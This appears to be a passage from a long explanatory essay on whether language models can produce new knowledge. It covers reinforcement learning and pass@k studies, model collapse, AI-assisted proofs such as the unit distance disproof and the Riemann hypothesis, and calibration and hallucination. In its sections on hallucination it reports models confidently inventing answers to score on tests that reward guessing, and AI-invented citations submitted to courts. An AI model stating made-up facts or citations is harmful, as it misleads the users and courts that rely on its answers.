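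Tools can give a model computation or new information. A calculator does arithmetic for the model, while a thermometer provides a reading that no fixed text could. A model that runs an experiment can also choose its questions, whereas a corpus contains only answers to questions people happened to ask. A critic can fairly say that what the model learns this way did not come from the text alone.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model

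Reinforcement learning with a verifier changes the model's weights. Each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. A proof checker's verdict already follows from the rules of logic, but a verdict from an experiment can be new information about the world.

To test whether such training adds abilities or only brings out existing ones, many researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, and its attempts are independent, then

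$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero.

| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but it can no longer solve B.

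Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, code and questions about images, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

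Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning, so its success on these problems was mostly not luck. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and did not go beyond it. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

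However, pass@k at a large k is a generous standard. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a pass@1024 of 64%, but a user with no way to check the answers couldn't tell which one was right. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually succeed, though not within the number of attempts they used.

Some later experiments did find new abilities. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that combined them. The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than in training. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue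 that pass@k comparisons like Yue's hold only for tasks that the base model already does well.

Reinforcement learning on single operations did not teach the model to combine them, though. The training had to include combinations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with tasks such as inserting items into a list and deleting them. Training on single steps did not reliably help with sequences, but training on sequences usually helped with single steps too.

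In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial rewriting rules, so they could check exactly what was new. Two such rules might turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". After reinforcement learning, the model would turn "bae" straight into "a", a valid shortcut that never appeared as a single step in its pretraining data. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

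Those problems were hard only in the sense that the ordinary solution, written out step by step, did not fit into the 256 tokens the model could write. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of them, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model learned new shortcuts than that it could reach new answers.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test by training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. The model learned to reduce "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which is correct because "Y xor Y" is always false. No demonstration had included this step and no training problem had required it, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

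In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman found that reinforcement learning produced no new strategies. They first taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. With reinforcement learning, the version taught both methods learned which one suited each puzzle, and reached at least 95% accuracy on harder puzzles. Those taught only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and none discovered the other method. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

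These findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. Reinforcement learning can combine known steps into procedures that the base model hardly ever produces, especially when the training problems require it. The experiments give no example of a method that appeared without suitable steps to build it from, but mathematicians also build their proofs from known steps. The experiments used fairly small models and much less training than the leading companies use, so they can't show the limits of this process.

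### Training on model output

The data processing inequality is more worrying when models learn from text that other models wrote, because each generation can lose information about the world but cannot add any.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 sentences about a city's buses mentions the night bus. A model learns the frequency of every sentence perfectly, then generates 1,000 sentences at random according to those frequencies. The probability that none of them mentions the night bus is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model trained only on the generated sentences can't learn about the night bus, and neither can any later model trained only on the previous one's output. As this process repeats, rare facts disappear first and common ones make up more of the text.

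Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" and demonstrated it in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation, though much less so when they kept a tenth of the original data. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse did not occur when they added each generation's text to the original data instead of replacing it. In the bus example, the sentence about the night bus would then stay in the training data for every generation.

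Outside checks also help. A proof checker can remove false proofs before they enter the training data, and new measurements can correct errors that copying would preserve. But a filter can't restore a fact that has disappeared, and it can reduce variety further if it keeps only one kind of answer. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, and the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may be a mild case of the same problem. Careless training therefore risks collapse, but this doesn't show that model-written text is useless for learning.

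### The novelty horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim to have found a boundary that language models cannot cross. A task lies beyond it if it requires any of the following:

- extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains them all
- causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not encode
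- information from after the end of the training data

The condition about later information is correct for a model without new input, but a prompt or an instrument can supply the missing information. The condition about causal reasoning is hard to apply because one would need to know what a model has encoded before it fails.

The convex hull condition is a poor guide to what networks can do. The network that learned addition modulo 113 received each number as an arbitrary symbol. One can write the pair 100 and 50 as a list of 226 digits, with a 1 among the first 113 places for the 100, a 1 among the last 113 for the 50, and zeros elsewhere. No weighted average of other pairs gives this list, because each of them has a 1 where this list has a zero. Every unseen pair therefore lay outside the convex hull of the training pairs, but the network still got almost all of them right.

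Kimuya and colleagues measured voltage and current in a short circuit with diodes, components that conduct strongly only above a certain voltage. They then had a language model write a script to generate such data, once from basic circuit values and once from the full experimental procedure. In a parallel test, the model produced the numbers directly. They say the same model produced both sets of scripted data, and they mention GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama as examples of the technology, not as the models they tested.

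The invented data fitted Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, too closely to be convincing. The real measurements deviated from the law by about 6 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ohms, but the invented ones deviated by only about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> ohms. A deviation that small is a computer's rounding error, so the script had probably calculated one quantity from the others instead of simulating separate, noisy measurements. Even with the full procedure, the model kept the voltage below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' characteristic behaviour does not appear. The model had the information it needed to avoid this, so it was a real mistake in physics.

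Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot extrapolate beyond the novelty horizon, "which is essential for novel discovery", but a test of one circuit can't establish that. They also asked the model to invent the readings of an instrument it had no access to. The exact noise in that circuit on that day left no trace in any training text, so the data processing inequality rules out recovering it from that text, whether by a model or a physicist. A physicist who made up the readings would be committing fraud, even if they looked realistic. A better test of discovery would give the model the real measurements and ask it to find the law behind them.

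## Discoveries made with language models as a test

Researchers who test reinforcement learning usually choose problems whose answers they already know. Open problems are a better test of the claim that language models cannot produce new knowledge, and in 2026 the models solved several famous ones. Few critics now deny the results, but critics and defenders disagree about who made the discoveries and in what sense they are new.

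### What counts as new

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody had before. A child who works out that two odd numbers always add up to an even number has discovered something new to her, though mathematicians have known it since antiquity.

People have sometimes mistaken a language model's retrieval of known results for discovery. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, according to the website Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions. Such literature search is useful, but it isn't evidence that language models can produce new knowledge.

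Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea:

- **Combining** familiar ideas, as when someone joins two notes about buses that mention the same stop.
- **Exploring** a space of possibilities with fixed rules, for example by looking for the fastest route through a known network.
- **Changing** the space itself, for example by giving up the assumption that buses run on fixed lines and sending them wherever passengers call from.

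The claim that language models can't produce new knowledge is false if a model finds a new theorem, even through long and tedious exploration.

### Points at distance one

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if you place n points in the plane.

A square grid with spacing 1 gives about two pairs per point, since each point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points. Erdős did better by using a longer distance. In a large grid, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four of them lie in the same row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of 5 turns all these distances into 1 and gives six pairs per point. Some longer distances work even better:

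| Squared distance | Other points at that distance | Pairs per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 25 | 12 | 6 |
| 65 | 16 | 8 |
| 325 | 24 | 12 |

But longer distances need larger grids, so the gain grows very slowly. Erdős's grids have about n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup> pairs, where c is a constant, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that in every arrangement the exponent has to sink towards 1 like this. The model proved him wrong. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least

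$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

pairs at distance 1.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) published a simplified proof and their individual comments. The construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Some primes split into factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of each prime gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both lie at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime roughly doubles the number of choices but also increases the distance.

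The model used larger number systems, called number fields, in which a single prime can split into many factors. It kept the primes fixed and let the fields grow, so the number of choices increased exponentially. Normally other quantities grow too and can cancel this gain, but number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build infinite "towers" of fields in which these quantities grow slowly enough that the gain outweighs them. Projecting the resulting high-dimensional grid onto the plane gives the points.

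Most of the components were already known. Alon and colleagues trace the towers to Golod and Shafarevich, the method for controlling how primes split to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and a counting argument to Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The main new step was to let the fields grow without limit in this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had little reason to try this. The natural generalisation takes more and more points from one fixed field, but every field then gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so the choice of field doesn't seem to matter. Jacob Tsimerman had looked briefly for a counterexample with fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

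People posed the problem, checked the answer and improved the proof. The model produced its argument in one go, and people then revised the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The model's proof controlled many primes at once, and Sawin noticed that controlling one was enough. With the numbers in the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, so n would have to be around 2 to the power 10<sup>37</sup> before n<sup>ε</sup> made a noticeable difference. Erdős's conjecture is false, but these counterexamples are too large to draw.

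### How far the idea was from what people knew

The nine mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the model's work was. Arul Shankar read its written reasoning and concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". In most of that reasoning, the model was looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. He thinks people missed it because finding it required someone to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, persist with other number fields, and know the relevant number theory.

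Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts could have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Even if she is right, the discovery was new, since nobody had made it before.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from existing knowledge. Imagine giving experts the shortest series of hints from which they could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly

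$$2^k+t$$

The first term is there because experts can do without a hint by trying every option. A ten-bit hint saves them from trying 1,024 possibilities. Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. This takes one bit to write down, but it should count for more because it is surprising. If experts give the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, learning that it is false gives them −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3, bits. A later hint would be to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small.

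Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a related Erdős problem. He had at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to hear that it had found a counterexample instead, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea. But he predicted that models would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

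### Failures and credit

Wood also objects that a famous success doesn't show how often models claim a proof and are wrong. OpenAI provided some evidence on this in October 2026, when it released manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 research problems in mathematics. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000, so the rate was roughly 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later because of a sign error. A single correct solution that nobody had before is enough to refute the claim that language models produce no new knowledge, but the success rate matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an unchecked proof.

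In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network, in time proportional to the number of possible links. A 1995 algorithm achieves this speed on average by making random choices, but nobody had found one that always achieves it without them. The three were unusually explicit about credit, saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified the result. Researchers have little incentive to understate their own part in solving a famous problem, so their account is good evidence of where the ideas came from, though it cannot show what the model drew on.

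The credit is less clear for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite in these equations. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof, and that it has passed a computer check. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people may have supplied the most valuable hint. The theorem would still be new, but it would be weaker evidence that a model can choose a promising approach by itself.

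### The Riemann hypothesis

Two months later Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, for example, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x from 2,657 upwards is less than

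$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

which is about 550 for x = 1,000,000. Since the hypothesis is now a theorem, so is this bound.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis that summer, which failed but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the critical line. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search for the November proof, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one that seemed to allow a combination of two ideas, and that Claude supplied a key idea near the end. His guidance makes the proof weaker evidence than the unit distance result about what a model can do alone.

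Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the only paper was a four-page note. The code compiled without errors, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard formal version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland's tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also showed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

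It is harder to say what is new in the proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador used Claude to sort the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed between fields, both the highest figures of the five. Zador thinks the proof came from a very wide search through known mathematics, and writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.

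The map is weak evidence for this. Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that the program sorted the files by their names and the names of the results in them. This method can only assign a new idea to an existing field. A very long proof is also more likely to touch many fields. Mathematicians are still trying to understand the argument, and its 17 million lines could contain useful concepts that nobody has recognised yet.

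### A fact about the past

In October 2026 Anthropic reported a discovery outside mathematics. Some widely used American encryption standards contain "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explaining their origin. Some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Others had searched for years for a joke phrase that an employee remembered as their source. An internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

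A guess of this kind is easy to check by running the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds. If the clock counted seconds and the search covered ten years, there would be about 315 million starting times, which a computer could easily try. A 160-bit seed has 2<sup>160</sup> possible values, so the probability that at least one wrong starting time would produce it by chance is about 2 × 10<sup>−40</sup>.

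Whoever generated the seeds presumably knew how, so the fact may not have been new to history in Boden's sense. But the public did not know it, and the people looking for it had failed to find it. Logic alone could not have established it, since the agency could have used another method. The published seeds contained information about their origin, and the model extracted it through inference and computation.

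### Whether the language model made the discovery

A critic can object that the discoveries were made by whole systems, which include people, search software and proof checkers. This is a good objection to treating the Navier–Stokes result as evidence about a single language model, because thousands of agents worked on it. In Alpöge's case, a human expert guided the search.

The argument that the discovery comes from the checking is much less convincing for the unit distance problem, where the model received the problem and wrote the proof in one go. Mathematicians checked the result, but journal referees also check proofs and aren't credited with discovering the theorems. The same applies to a program that checks a finished proof. If a model receives the program's verdicts while it is still searching, however, the checking does contribute to the discovery, because the model can abandon steps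 that fail.

These models have gone through extensive post-training, probably including reinforcement learning on mathematics, so their results don't show that predicting text is enough for such discoveries. A critic can still hold an older version of the critique and doubt that a base model could make them. But ChatGPT and Claude have had post-training, and the claim that they cannot come up with anything new is false.

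### Recombination of a high order

Critics can also describe the unit distance proof as recombination, since it applies known number theory to a known geometric problem. In Boden's terms, the model combined ideas from two fields and then explored constructions that people had dismissed, but it did not clearly change the conceptual space. Bloom notes that the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, and he is only moderately confident that it has improved our understanding of geometry.

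This description is fair, but it is very different from the claim that language models stitch together sequences of words. The model had to work out that the gain from splitting primes would outweigh everything that grew along with it, and no text it had read could have contained that result. Mathematicians often make discoveries by applying a method from one field to another. Gowers says he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

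A critic could instead claim that language models never change the space, for example by inventing the concepts of a new theory. The unit distance proof is compatible with this claim, but nobody understands the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it is compatible too. Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador's map suggests unusual connections, which would fit the second possibility. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions as well.

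### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for language models because a correct proof settles whether a claim is true. A chemist or economist who gets 100 ideas from a model may have to spend months testing each one.

Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues found that a language model's research ideas looked better before they were tested than after. In 2024, experts judged research ideas on language technology without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.8 for those of human researchers. The following year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results. Ratings fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared. The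 studies used much weaker models than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about how to test research ideas than about how good a current model's ideas are.

Language models may also know too much about what researchers in a field already think. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, made small models ignorant of a single topic, such as vaccination or dental hygiene. They either removed the topic from the training data or continued training without it until the model had forgotten much of what it knew. These models suggested ideas about the topic, which a stronger model developed into proposals. The ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of ordinary models of the same size. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the topic was not a good substitute. The stronger model tended to make the proposals more conventional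 unless the researchers told it to follow the original idea.

This supports the critics' suspicion that training on human text draws models towards what people usually say. But the unit distance model spent most of its effort trying to refute what nearly every expert believed, so models don't always follow this tendency. D'Ambrosio and colleagues also scored ideas before anyone had tried them, and Si's second study shows how misleading such scores can be.

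The seeds show that a discovery outside mathematics can also be easy to check. Many scientific questions have no quick test, and on those a model's suggestion, like a scientist's, is only a hypothesis until someone runs the experiment. This makes a model's discoveries harder to recognise, but it does not show that a model can't have a correct and original idea.

### Proofs that nobody understands

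In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, agrees that a proof is a poorer sign of understanding when someone can generate it without understanding it. He proposes giving mathematicians as much credit for a new and compelling explanation as they used to get for a new proof.

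The Riemann proof is the clearest example of the problem. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn it into readable text ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading the Lean code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, and the reader would probably still not understand it.

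A critic can argue that this isn't mathematical knowledge, because knowing a theorem requires a proof that someone can follow. Most people who rely on Fermat's Last Theorem haven't followed its proof, but some experts have, and the others can trust them. Nobody has followed the whole Riemann proof. Confidence in it depends on programs, which can contain mistakes.

The checks remove much of the doubt about whether people know the theorem. The statement that the code proves is short enough for a person to read, and experts vetted it before the proof existed. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accept the proof. A shared mistake is still conceivable, but human referees also miss mistakes, especially in long proofs. It would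 be strange to say that people know a theorem when three referees have approved its proof, but not when all these programs have accepted it.

People therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why. This is already useful. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), hundreds of proved results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The Fields medallists are right that an explanation would be worth more, but the no-new-knowledge claim is about truths, and a truth can be new even if its proof is hard to read.

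The objection also doesn't apply to AI proofs in general. Nine mathematicians understood the unit distance proof well enough to shorten it to a few pages. Sawin then examined whether its method would work on two related problems and found serious obstacles in both. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics might soon be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The unit distance proof, at least, gave mathematicians more questions to work on.

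### Which claims the cases refute

The unit distance result is enough to refute the claim that language models cannot produce new knowledge. The model proved something that nobody had known and that most experts had believed to be false. The result is also a clear counterexample to any general claim that models only copy, because there was no earlier proof to copy, although the model may well have copied some standard steps.

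This proof is a counterexample to the claim that language models only recombine text, if that means recombining surface patterns. The claim still holds if recombination includes combining theorems and methods, but then it also applies to most human mathematics.

None of these cases refutes the meaning claim. Mathematicians can read and check a proof whether or not the model that wrote it understands what a prime is, just as islander A could learn from the octopus's message about ants and rain. But anyone who defends the meaning claim must accept that a system can do research at the highest level without understanding any of the words it uses. Many people will find this hard to believe, though it is consistent with the argument from form to meaning.

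A proof alone doesn't show whether a language model has a world model, because a proof is output and the question is about what happens inside the model. A model that can use towers of number fields in a proof may well represent how they are built, but showing this would take probes and interventions. Nobody outside OpenAI can run these on the model that solved the unit distance problem, because the company has kept it internal.

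## What a model's answers are evidence of

Nobody has to trust a language model to accept its proof of a theorem, because mathematicians or a proof checker can go through the steps. Most answers come without a proof, though. If a chat assistant tells a user that a drug is safe during pregnancy, or that most Danes support a tax, the answer could be evidence of three things:

- The world, if the user treats the answer as testimony, like the word of a witness or an expert.
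- What people have written, if the user treats it as a summary of the training text.
- What people think, if the user treats the model as a stand-in for them.

A model's answer can be good evidence of what people write even when it is poor evidence of what is true. For example, if a model repeats a popular myth about diet, its answer is false but may still reflect what people write about food.

### Testimony

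A reliable witness is sensitive to the truth, meaning she would have told a different story if the facts had been different. Independence matters when there are several witnesses, since a second one adds little if she got her story from the first. Accountability gives a witness a reason to be careful, because she will face consequences for a false story.

Critics say that language models lack sensitivity to truth. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because that is the most common continuation in its training text. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. Someone who finds a wet lawn can guess that it has rained and then check. Floridi and colleagues think that a model only guesses, and that it "cannot discern truth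 or verify explanations".

The astrology example shows that a model's sensitivity to truth depends on its sources, but it doesn't show that models lack this sensitivity altogether. If someone else had walked on the Moon first, the newspapers of 1969 would have printed that person's name, and a model trained on them would give that name too. Astrologers would have written much the same whether or not the stars affect anyone's character, so the answers of a model that learned from them aren't evidence either way.

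A model with a search engine or a laboratory instrument can check some of its guesses. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model's need for another system proves their point, which is fair if the question is about the model alone. But a model may also have some information about which of its answers are likely to be true.

### Calibration and hallucination

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to make language models calibrated in a similar sense. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so training pushes them towards the right level.

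A calibrated model can still produce many false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are reasonable, but the program around the model picks one date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

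Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this happens with facts that follow no pattern:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen only once}\;-\;\delta\;-\;\text{small terms}$$

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The formula builds on an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, about 20% of her next sightings will probably be of species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

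*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore doesn't make false statements inevitable, because a model can say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a list or with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood.

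Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but developers also want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model that is 30% sure of an answer then expects 0.3 points for guessing and none for admitting its doubt. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

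$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the guess that was worth 0.3 points is now worth −6.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, and when it came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. As arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains, it is the share of those questions on which the model made something up instead of admitting that it didn't know.

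GPT-5.5, for example, had a hallucination rate of 86%, and Artificial Analysis lists its best accuracy as 57%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, and only about 61% of the answers it gave were right. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for a newer Google model on an updated version of the test, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If the rate is defined the same way, at least 95% of the answers this model gave were right.

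A model that declines to answer nearly all the questions it would get wrong must have some way of distinguishing them from the others. This is evidence against the claim that models cannot tell true from false at all. But the model may be detecting how well its sources agree, in which case it will be confident about any mistake that most of them share.

Users may not know how uncertain a model is, either. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities, which users don't automatically see. GPT-4's probabilities also became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Asking the same question several times can help, since getting three different birthdays for the same person is a clear sign of guessing. Getting the same answer three times is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat a mistake.

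### Agreement is not a second witness

Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of working. She then reads a review article that supports it, and a supportive review is nine times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. Her confidence should rise to 90%. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise it to about 99%.

If she asks a language model instead and it agrees with the review, she may feel just as sure. But her confidence should stay at 90% if the model agrees only because it learned from that review. Counting the same evidence twice reduces the apparent risk of error from one in 10 to about one in 80, even though she has learned nothing more about the treatment. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Asking five models doesn't solve the problem, because their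 training texts overlap.

A model's answer is more useful to someone who hasn't read the literature than to an expert. A model can be more accurate than any of its sources when those sources make different errors, so it may be a better guide than one article chosen at random. It can also help an expert by redoing a calculation or pointing out that two studies contradict each other. The expert can then check the calculation or the studies instead of relying on the model.

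Models do worst on accountability, because they face no consequences for their mistakes. According to Voss, by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 in penalties for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

A thermometer, like a language model, suffers no consequences for being wrong, but people rely on it because someone has tested it. Testing can also justify relying on a language model, but the results apply less broadly. A thermometer that works in one room will usually work in the next, whereas a model's accuracy on famous people's birthdays is weak evidence of its accuracy on people its training text mentions only once.

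### Summaries of what people have written

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, and that thinking of them as intelligent agents is misleading. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people use it without assuming that the market understands wheat.

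Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik made a related argument in 2023. They distinguish passing on what others know from seeking the truth, as children do when they explore, get a surprising result and change their minds. In their view, language models are good at passing on knowledge and imitating but are not designed to find out what the world is like.

One study asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot was the useful choice because it had a round base. Over a set of such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, only 9%. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did about as well as people,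 scoring 83% compared with 88% for children and 85% for adults.

The older model's answers mostly followed association, which fits the theory well. GPT-4's result fits less well, because its score of 76% is much closer to the children's than to the older model's. The general claim that models imitate but don't innovate has since become untenable, at least in mathematics. But the cultural technology view doesn't depend on that claim, because a model can both summarise what people have written and prove new theorems.

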